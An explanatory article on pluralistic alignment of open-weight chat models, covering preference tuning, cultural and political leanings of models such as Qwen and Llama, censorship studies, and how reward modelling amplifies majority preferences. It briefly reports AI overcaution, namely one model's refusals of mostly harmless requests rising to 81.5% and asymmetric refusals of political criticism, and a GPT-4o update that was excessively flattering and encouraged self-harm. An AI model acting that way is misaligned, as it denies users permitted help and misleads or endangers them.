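# One Open Model, Many Cultures: Pluralistic and Customizable Alignment of Preference-Tuned Releases

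## What is a preference-tuned open release, and who depends on its values?

A preference-tuned open release is a chat model that its developer has trained to give the replies people prefer and then published for anyone to download, run and modify. The download contains the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. Models whose weights are published this way are called open-weight models, and the best-known families include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Businesses, public bodies and hobbyists build services on these models in places where people disagree about religion, family and politics, and each service starts with whatever value judgements the developer's training left in the weights. Pluralistic alignment is the study of how to make models serve people whose values conflict.

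The releaser is the organisation that trains and publishes the weights. A deployer is anyone who runs the model as a service for users, whether or not they change it first. A derivative model is a published model that somebody has trained further or merged with another.

### From base model to chat model

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since a web page could plausibly continue either way. Alibaba's Qwen team recommends against using its base model Qwen2.5-7B for conversation and suggests training it further instead.

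That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations to produce the assistant's side of a dialogue. The model still processes the chat as one long sequence of tokens. A chat template converts the messages into that sequence and adds markers for each speaker, as explained in *Chat templates* by Hugging Face, which runs the main website for publishing open models. The markers are a convention, so two chat models built on the same base can use different ones, but a model that receives the wrong markers performs far worse. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Swiss public universities and their supercomputing centre. Of the 3.7 million text examples assembled for its supervised fine-tuning, only about 16,000 were safety examples of the kind that teach refusals.

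Writing ideal replies is slow, and people often find it easier to recognise a good reply than to write one. Preference tuning therefore trains a model on a preference dataset, in which each entry holds a prompt, some candidate replies and a record of which reply somebody chose.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gives an example of a choice on which decent people differ. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One group wants a reply that affirms the user's faith ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength"), while another wants a secular one ("Remember that healing takes time"). Neither reply contains an error that more careful annotation would catch. Developers also collect the data by having a model write the candidate replies, so if it never produces the religious one, nobody can choose it.

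Zhang and colleagues built their own dataset, Community Alignment, by hiring 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Each annotator saw four candidate replies, picked one, wrote the next message and picked again, for two to four turns. This produced 233,319 comparisons. By the same paper's count, the older HH dataset holds 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from just 115 people.

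Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such a dataset to change how a chat model behaves. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that gives each reply to a prompt a single score, until the replies annotators chose tend to outscore the ones they rejected. The chat model then writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model's scores therefore substitute for the annotators' judgments on prompts they never saw. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrow population of labellers among the method's known limits.

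Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on the preference pairs themselves, without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Each update raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before the DPO stage. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred open models, describes a DPO stage with more than 200,000 pairs and lists Qwen 3 and Llama 4 among earlier open models that used the method.

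A model, rather than a person, now often chooses the preferred replies. The Jais developers had a leading commercial-grade model judge them. For the larger, 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 model, Xu and colleagues collected replies from 24 different models and had one of Alibaba's Qwen models score each for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. They then paired the best-scoring reply to each prompt with the worst, which gave 245,898 pairs. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model was trained on its own replies, which a smaller Qwen model scored only for helpfulness. So a Swiss public institution wrote or adopted the criteria, but a model tuned by a Chinese company applied them. Any leanings that model has could plausibly enter the Apertus weights.

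These stages can change a model's behaviour substantially. On a set of requests that look dangerous but are mostly harmless, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5% after the alignment stages, with most of the rise coming from DPO. Xu and colleagues caution that some of those requests do deserve refusal, so the increase is more informative than the refusal rate itself. The increase was an unintended side effect of training the model to give higher-scoring replies in general.

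Apertus also has a training stage for values. Its developers publish a charter of principles that should guide the model. A judge model compares a reply with the charter and comments on how to bring the reply closer to it. Training then moves the model towards the reply it would favour if it could see those comments. The model followed the charter better when it critiqued itself than when a Qwen model judged it, with win rates of 73.2% and 67.4%. But self-critique lowered mathematics performance by about 3%, and the team chose Qwen. They released the larger model without the charter stage because the stage had appeared to damage its mathematics, though they later traced the damage to a configuration mismatch. Two models from the same release therefore had different training in values because of concerns about mathematics.

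### What the releaser publishes and what a deployer can change

A deployer needs at least the tuned weights and the chat template. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Google and Alibaba also publish base versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and that the developers of OLMo and Apertus go further by disclosing the training data and the weights saved from each later stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents a similarly full release. The Apertus developers also publish the preference pairs and the charter, so an outsider can check what the judge rewarded. The base version matters most to a deployer with different values, who can use it to redo the preference tuning from the start. A deployer with only the tuned weights must work against or around the preferences already in them.

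The lightest change a deployer can make is to add a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's messages, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Hugging Face's guide gives the example of a system prompt that tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate. A parish could write one saying that its users are practising Catholics who welcome prayer.

A deployer can also train an adapter, a small set of added parameters, while the original weights stay frozen, then attach it when running the model. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) made 32 separate adapters for each of its base models, so one large file can serve many variants. *Small Is Enough* (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5 chat models of up to 7 billion parameters on a single laptop graphics processor. Those adapters changed writing style, which is some distance from moral judgement, so the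 result shows how little hardware the training needs but not how readily values shift.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight and yields a complete new model. Continued pretraining returns to the original task of predicting raw text, typically to add a language or a field of knowledge. It can take a lot of compute. Apertus 1.5 continues the training of Apertus 1.0, and its smaller model took about 4 trillion more tokens and some 225,000 processor-hours, much of it to add images and sound. The charter stage, the training most directly concerned with values, took two hours on 128 processors for the same model, roughly a thousandth as much compute. A regional project that only aimed to improve Romansh or Yoruba would need far less than 4 trillion tokens.

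Developers can pass on a model's values even when they modify it for unrelated reasons. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open model projects, lists quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that they fit on cheaper machines, and distillation, which uses one model to train a smaller one. A developer who does either to save money may pass on the original model's way of consoling the bereaved without thinking about it.

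### The people along the chain

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, sort the people around a language model into data workers, model developers, end users and indirect stakeholders. Releasing the weights openly adds other parties between the developer and the user.

Early in the process, annotators make the choices that supply the "human preferences" for preference tuning, but they rarely decide what to ask or which values to put first. Ziems and colleagues point out that project managers and clients usually make those decisions. The releaser chooses the annotators or the judge model, the prompts and the criteria. A derivative developer then retrains the weights, perhaps for another language and perhaps without any contact with the releaser. The deployer picks one of the resulting models, writes a system prompt and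 offers the service. Users see only the reply, and most have little say in the earlier steps.

The last group is people who never use the model themselves. Ziems and colleagues describe a physician who uses one to take clinical notes, which affect the patient, the family and the insurer. Similarly, in the bereavement example, if a nurse asks an assistant to draft a condolence letter, the family receives religious or secular consolation from a system they did not choose and may not know about.

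Many of these chains start from the same few model families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 942 million cumulative downloads of Qwen models by March 2026, nearly double the figure for Llama, and found that 69% of the new derivatives published in February 2026 descended from Qwen. One chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 3,027 fine-tuned descendants, according to the family tree on the page of one derivative, Zwwwwwq's *PERM-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*.

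Downloads are a rough measure of dependence. Automated software tests inflate them, while a company that serves a model to a million customers may add only one download. The derivative counts rely on uploaders to declare the parent model. The 69% combines descendants of Qwen's base models and its chat models, so it shows how many developers build on Qwen's weights but not how many of them inherit its preference tuning.

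### Why a download differs from a service

A company that hosts its own model keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the host can monitor use, revoke a customer's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and switch the model off. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT. After outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, the company went back to the previous one. OpenAI could not do the same for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over 3 million downloads a month. It could publish a corrected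 file, but each deployer could ignore it.

The releaser cannot enforce settings either. A content filter released with the weights runs on the deployer's computer, and Casper and colleagues call such external safeguards trivial to disable. Deployers can also change a recommended system prompt. If the releaser included an instruction to always offer both a religious and a secular consolation, any deployer could delete it.

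The releaser also cannot see what happens to the model after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes three partial substitutes: building identifying signals into the model, watching the derivatives that people post publicly, and inferring likely misuse from what customers attempt on comparable hosted systems. A deployer who keeps a derivative private escapes most of these. The Apertus team requires downloaders to accept a use policy and sends them updates through the same access system. Deployers can learn about a correction this way, but it is not automatically applied to their copies.

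All this also makes local adaptation possible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues against open release of the most capable systems, but it recognizes real benefits of open weights, including customization for underserved languages, private local use and less dependence on a few providers. A releaser who could block a hateful derivative could also block a derivative made for a religious minority.

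### Three meanings of pluralism

A developer who wants one model to serve people who disagree could have quite different goals. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three of them.

Overton pluralism means giving the whole range of reasonable answers to a question that has no single correct one. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas a public regards as acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. Such a model might reply to the bereaved user: "Some people find strength in prayer and their congregation, others in time, friends or a counsellor. Would any of these help you?" Somebody still has to decide which answers fall inside the window, and a badly drawn window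 produces false balance. A grieving person might also find a list of options colder than either of the replies it combines.

Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a perspective that someone has specified. A model told that it serves a Christian congregation replies, "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength," but leaves faith out when told that it serves a secular counselling line. This definition is the closest to what deployers do when they customize a release. Someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels invite stereotypes, because a model can't infer whether a user prays from the fact that she is Brazilian.

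Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a specified population would. Suppose 60% of a country favours the religious consolation and 40% the secular one. The model then gives the religious reply in six conversations out of ten and the secular one ("Remember that healing takes time") in the other four. Researchers need this when they use a model to simulate a survey. When the model is consoling people, though, the reply is random, so a devout user may get the secular reply and an atheist the prayer. Sorensen and colleagues do not recommend distributional pluralism for every use, and they note that a single model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions of pluralism at once.

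Each of these definitions is incomplete until someone specifies whose judgements count. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) require any claim of pluralism to state whether success is defined by the preferences of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. These are different targets, even though the same survey data can supply all three. The relevant people may be fairly clear for a hospital in Lyon, but they are not for a model that anyone in the world can download. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general model should target but do not answer the question.

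Wu and Bodhwani use a small calculation to show that the choice can hide large errors. Their calculation can be applied to the bereavement example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer the religious reply. The population as a whole is then evenly split. A model that has the groups backwards, giving the religious reply to 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, also has an even split overall. A deployer who checked only the national total would therefore miss an error of 60 percentage points in each group.

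## Whose values does a released chat model express by default?

A chat model's default values are the value judgements it expresses when nobody has instructed it otherwise, as when a deployer downloads it and writes no system prompt. On everyday requests, chat models from many developers tend to give secular and individualist replies. On international politics, their replies differ, partly with the developer's country and partly with the language of the question. How firmly either result holds depends a good deal on how researchers asked the questions.

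### Everyday requests in five countries

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset, also surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region. The 60 prompts were ordinary chatbot requests, such as explaining who the Normans were or writing a funny wedding toast for a groom the user once dated. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts in a local language and picked a favourite from four replies to each.

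Most of the replies varied along two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, while secular-rational values give these less weight and allow more social change. The other dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first and tend to go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values favour individual autonomy, tolerance of foreigners and LGBTQ+ people, and a say in public decisions.

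For each prompt, the researchers had Meta's Llama 3.3 write replies from different value perspectives, then picked three by hand, one for each end of a dimension and one balanced. The fourth option was Llama's ordinary reply. A choice scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. A participant's score on a dimension was the average over their choices.

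Then 21 models answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which way each reply leaned relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on both the secular-rational and self-expression sides, and they matched 41% of human preference scores. Zhang and colleagues counted a person as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. The other 59% were therefore more traditional or more survival-minded than every model. The matched 41% would not necessarily be happy with the replies, because someone far more secular than any model can also count as matched.

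The main analysis behind the figure also dropped every case in which a participant picked Llama's default reply, because that reply usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive and so gave one side two entries. Participants picked it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. With those choices included, people's scores skewed towards self-expression, though many in every country still fell on the survival side, and scores on the traditional dimension stayed balanced. Many people evidently like the default reply when they see it beside alternatives, though their reasons may have nothing to do with values.

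Within each country, people's scores vary widely on both dimensions, though part of that spread is probably noise. About 70% of the prompts used these two dimensions, so each participant saw roughly seven prompts per dimension if the split was even. Excluding choices of Llama's ordinary reply, a typical American's score on one dimension rests on about three choices. Averages of three choices vary a lot even when people pick at random, whereas each model's score covers every relevant prompt. The survey is therefore better evidence that the models lean one way than of how far any two people differ.

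The comparison between countries is more reliable, since noise largely cancels out over 3,000 people. The countries' distributions looked much alike, and nationality explained little about which replies people preferred. If that holds generally, five national versions of a release would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. It may not hold for more sensitive subjects. The survey questions that separate countries on these dimensions are about God, abortion and homosexuality, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their everyday prompts gave national differences little chance to appear.

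The models' lean also depended on language, so even a single release can have more than one default. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival-oriented replies. When asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, the smaller Llama 3.1 wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi.

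### What post-training adds

A model's defaults could come from the web text that taught the base model to predict words, or from post-training, everything a developer does afterwards to make a chat model. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to separate their effects on national preferences. They compared the base model with its chat version in seven open-weight families of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western developers (Meta, Google and France's Mistral) and four from Chinese ones.

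Bladon and Bent tested the model on 79 scenarios, each describing a dispute between two countries. In one, an aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down and kills the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B calls the incursion deliberate. The model had to pick the country that acted more justifiably and, in a separate run, the one that acted less justifiably. They ran the scenarios with 28 pairs of countries and swapped the order of the names. They based their main results on the 31 scenarios where the model usually gave opposite answers to the two questions, as it would if it had a real preference.

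They measured the preference from the probabilities that a model assigned to the two answers, as log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Zero means no preference. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for a country, and +3 about 20 to 1. These are the scores for favouring China when the prompts were in English:

| Developer and model | Base model | Chat model |
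|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 9B | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 7B | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 9B | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Six of the seven models shifted towards their developer's country or region. Qwen went from statistically neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. GLM and Baichuan moved the same way but ended near neutral, while Yi, the exception, moved slightly against China. All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04.

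Six out of seven is weak evidence for a general rule. If each model's direction were a coin toss, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125), though a test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. Two of the six are also doubtful. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the two permitted answers, so its starting point means little. GLM's base model behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on some instruction data. "The developer's side" is also a loose description of the Western results, because Mistral's chat model disfavoured France in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when the prompts were in French (+0.45).

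The evidence for Qwen is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on remembered facts about China. When Bladon and Bent substituted invented countries, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest of eight and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its score on the "more justifiably" question from +3.09 to +1.37. But the forced choice affects the result here too. When Qwen first explained its reasoning in a sentence or two, its score fell to +0.84, and its final answers split almost evenly between China and the other country. Someone who uses Qwen to write a paragraph about a border dispute may never notice a preference that is obvious in a multiple-choice test.

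Nobody outside Alibaba can say which part of post-training produced the shift, or whether the company intended it. Bladon and Bent note that training for helpfulness or safety could change such preferences as a side effect. This is plausible, since the Apertus developers unintentionally made their model refuse far more often.

Post-training also moves models in different directions on other values. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how base and chat versions weigh a cultural norm against an individual's preference. Llama's chat version moved furthest towards the individual's preference, Qwen's moved slightly towards it, and DeepSeek's and Mistral's moved towards the norm.

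### What the training text adds

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) put more of the responsibility on data in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for overlap with two kinds of state-coordinated media: newspaper articles that follow government scripts, and articles from a Communist Party study app. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain leaders and institutions, almost 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out official domains would miss most of them.

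The team tested how such text affects a model by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on state-scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news about similar topics, and a third on random Chinese web pages. All three then received the same English instruction tuning. GPT-4o compared their answers to Chinese questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had only the instruction tuning.

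After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text shifted its answers in the same direction, but less. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on random web pages still described China as an autocratic state, while the one trained on scripted news called it a democratic country. Scripted news had a larger effect than other state-controlled news on similar subjects, so a generally warmer tone towards China in Chinese writing cannot fully explain the shift.

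The experiment may exaggerate what happens in ordinary training, because the articles came last in Llama's training and later examples probably influence a model's weights more. Waight and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism, because commercial developers don't disclose enough for anyone to reproduce their training.

They did find the expected pattern in commercial models. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and English, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing each one's original language. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8%, no better than guessing. In a comparison of 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of their official language's speakers, models tended to give more pro-government answers in the local language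 than in English where the press was less free. This last result is a correlation, and many things besides state media vary with press freedom.

### How both findings can hold

Bladon and Bent mostly kept the language fixed and compared a model before and after post-training. Waight and colleagues kept the post-training fixed and changed the text the model was trained on beforehand, or kept the model fixed and changed the language. The two studies measured different effects, and a model can have both.

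Bladon and Bent's results show a trace of the effect that the *Nature* study describes. All seven base models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. On average, switching to Chinese did not move the chat models reliably further than it moved the base models (p = 0.66). Some language-linked lean therefore seems to exist before post-training, and the Llama experiment shows how it could arise and survive generic English tuning. Post-training can then add a much larger preference, as it apparently did with Qwen. Waight and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of their prompts, in English as well as Chinese, a difference that language cannot explain.

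A near-zero score does not prove that a base model is neutral, either. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that such a model may have leanings that a choice between two letters does not reveal. Instead of asking questions, *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured how well models predict text from different political parties. Across five base models and their chat versions, texts from far-right and nationalist parties were harder to predict than those from social democrats. The base and chat scores on European Parliament speeches were almost perfectly correlated, so post-training changed little on this measure. Predicting a party's text well does not mean supporting the party, but the result shows that a chat model keeps much of its base model's greater familiarity with some political voices than with others.

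The developer's location also affects every stage of a model's development. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that it influences the choice of training data, the languages a model supports and the rules for moderating its answers. Comparisons of finished models cannot separate these effects.

A deployer who redid the post-training from Qwen's base model would probably avoid most of the chat version's large lean, but would keep whatever the base model had picked up from Chinese-language text. Users who write in Chinese would be the most likely to encounter what remains.

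### When Chinese models answer questions about other countries

Most tests of political bias in Chinese models use questions about China. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a researcher at CEIAS, an institute in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 other countries and entities, including Taiwan, whose status is contested. The questions, asked first in English and then in Mandarin, ranged from cuisine and geography to elections, human rights and foreign policy. Anthropic's Claude graded each answer from 0 to 3 by how far material about China displaced material about the country in question, and a 2 or 3 counted as a failure.

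In English, fewer than one answer in ten failed, and the failures clustered by topic. It made little difference whether a country was friendly or hostile to China. Questions about food, geography and history mostly drew normal answers, while questions about political opposition, minorities or the international order often didn't. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi gave one sentence on Australia and then turned to the Communist Party's leadership and China's commitment to peaceful development. On the ten most sensitive topics, the failure rates were:

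| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Taiwan, which CEIAS analysed separately, was an exception to the rule about topics. Even Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine began with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

These numbers measure a hosted service more than the released models, because the questions went through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts that may add their own system prompts or run modified versions. Each model answered each question once per language, a single AI model graded the answers without a blinded human panel, and the Mandarin questions were automatic translations. CEIAS does not establish whether the same models would behave this way on a deployer's own machine, which matters most to anyone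 building on the weights.

Qwen's place in the table also shows that a result from one test can't be assumed to hold on another. Qwen 2.5 had by far the strongest pro-China preference in Bladon and Bent's forced choices, but the much larger Qwen 3.5 inserted Chinese positions less often than Kimi or DeepSeek in either language. The two Qwen models are also from different generations, and the tests measure different things.

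Refusals are a cruder measure but easier to count. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were worse than refusals, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

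All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests a more targeted cause than weak technology or patchy data. China's rules on AI-generated content are the obvious candidate, and ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was released before those rules took effect. Pan and Xu do not claim that the rules caused the refusals, since ChatGLM's academic origins could explain its lower refusal rate just as well.

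American models have a related problem. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten commercial models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% for five freer countries. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick complied with every request for a protest flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles and refused every one against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. The testers were in Australia, where Thai law doesn't apply. A deployer in Melbourne who downloaded Maverick would have taken on a speech norm that neither they nor their users had chosen.

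### How far to trust a test of a model's values

Two tests of Chinese models in early 2026 gave opposite results on whether the models follow the official line more in English or in Chinese. On questions about a country's Taiwan policy, CEIAS found failures in about 71% of English answers and 95% of Mandarin ones. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found more failures in English on ten questions about Taiwan's own status. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese and one in English, while Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English.

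Different scoring criteria explain some of this. CEIAS counted how much China displaced another country. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, passed an answer only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, which is one side's position in the dispute. Kimi's supposed language gap is a difference of one answer out of ten.

Questionnaires written for people cause further problems. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave models World Values Survey questions in three languages and compared their answers with those of people in five countries. The match changed significantly depending on whether a model answered directly or reasoned first, and on whether it gave its most likely answer or one picked at random from the likely ones. Two common ways of scoring the match agreed only weakly.

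Both scores also treat each question separately. People who call religion very important tend to answer other questions in predictable ways. A model could match a country's average on every question while combining the answers in ways that hardly any of its citizens would. Libovický therefore proposes checking whether a model's answers go together as people's do.

Small changes in wording can also affect the results. Lerner and Yvon cite several studies in which "agree or disagree" and "disagree or agree" could produce different answers from the same model, and another in which base models' answers varied too much with phrasing for a survey to be usable. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that models' scores varied by 9.3% of their average across five wordings of a standard 40-item values questionnaire. When the same models chose what to do in concrete scenarios, the variation was 2.5%.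 However, even a consistent answer to an invented dilemma can be a poor guide to what a model tells a user who never mentions values.

Even reading a model's answer can introduce errors. Yi's chat model tends to open its reply with a bracket or a few words of preamble, so at first it appeared to give almost no probability to either permitted answer. By that measure, post-training had moved the model towards China. Once Bladon and Bent corrected for the bracket, the shift was away from China.

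Zhang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by scoring ordinary replies to ordinary requests. Their weak point is the judge, which matched the human labels on 80 to 84% of replies for the traditional dimension and 88 to 91% for the survival dimension. Errors on that scale could make a single model's position less certain, but they are unlikely to put nearly all of the 21 models in the same corner.

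Large differences in score are more likely than small ones to hold up when the question is reworded. Bladon and Bent reworded their question three ways for Qwen and Mistral, and the scores moved by up to 30% but never changed sign. Qwen's rise from −0.15 to +2.91 is far larger than those shifts. The difference between Baichuan (+0.17) and GLM (−0.10) might not hold up, so a deployer choosing between those two should put little weight on which scored as friendlier to China.

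## Why can one round of preference tuning not fit groups that disagree?

Preference tuning gives each reply a single score, even when the annotators whose choices produced it have opposite values. Training then makes the model favour the higher-scoring reply, often far more heavily than the annotators did, so the preference of a modest majority can end up in nearly all of the model's replies. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix this. Part of the problem also arises earlier, when the candidate replies are so alike that none suits a minority.

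### How a 58% vote becomes 96% of replies

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score r, and that the chance of somebody choosing reply A over reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

When two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts that each will be chosen 50% of the time. If one scores higher by 1, its predicted rate is about 73%, and if it scores higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to bring the predicted rates as close as possible to the recorded ones. The formula has no term for who is choosing, so it treats a split vote as if one typical person sometimes picked the worse reply at random.

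The developer then tunes the chat model towards high scores while penalising it for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give the standard objective: maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A larger β holds the model closer to the reference. The best solution has a simple form:

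tuned probability of a reply ∝ reference probability × exp(r / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same solution, so it has the same problem.

In the earlier example of the bereaved user, if 60% of annotators choose the secular reply nine times in ten and the other 40% choose the religious one nine times in ten, the secular reply wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of all comparisons. Bradley-Terry converts this into a score gap of ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32. If the reference model gives the two replies equally often and β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the secular reply by about 25. The tuned model then gives the secular reply about 96% of the time, so the 40% of users who usually prefer the religious reply almost never see it.

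With β at 1, the model gives the secular reply 58% of the time, matching the vote. Each user's reply is random, as under distributional pluralism, so only 52% of users get the reply their group leans towards, compared with 59% when β was 0.1, even though matching the vote sounds fairer. A fixed mixture of the two replies can reach at most 60%, and only by always giving the reply the majority leans towards. A model given each user's group could reach 100%.

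The result also depends on the reference model's starting odds. Suppose a derivative developer takes a release that gives the secular reply 99 times in 100 and tunes it only on the religious group's choices. Those choices favour the religious reply by a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. With β at 1, tuning cuts the odds of the secular reply from 99 to 1 down to 11 to 1, so the model still gives it in 92% of conversations. With β at 0.1, the model gives the religious reply almost every time. A higher β, chosen to preserve the model's other abilities, can therefore also preserve the first developer's values.

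The 58% is also ambiguous. If every annotator were mildly torn and chose the secular reply 58% of the time, the pooled record would look just like one from two firmly opposed groups. Giving nearly everyone the secular reply does little harm if people are mildly torn, but it fails the religious 40% if the groups are real. A developer who has only single, anonymous comparisons can't tell which is the case, no matter how many they collect.

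### Compromise replies and the Borda count

With three or more candidate replies, the one a reward model ranks first may not be the one most people prefer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, the average rate at which a reply beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it.

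Add a mixed reply to the example, one that mentions both faith and time. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the replies secular, mixed, religious, and 40% rank them mixed, religious, secular. Each row below gives the share of people who choose that reply over each of the others:

| Reply | Over secular | Over mixed | Over religious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
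| Religious | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The mixed reply gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer the secular reply to it. If annotators see each pair equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores put the mixed reply 0.31 above the secular one, which implies that only 42% of people would prefer the secular reply. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the tuned model gives the mixed reply about 95% of the time. One score per reply can't match people's preferences on all three pairs, and the mixed reply's score rises because everyone prefers it to the religious one.

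Many people would call this a good result, because the mixed reply is everybody's first or second choice, while the secular reply comes last for 40%. But the developer may not know that the training applies this rule, and the outcome depends on which candidate replies are on the list. If the religious reply, which nobody ranks first, is removed, the secular reply wins by 60 to 40. Whoever writes the candidates can therefore influence which one wins.

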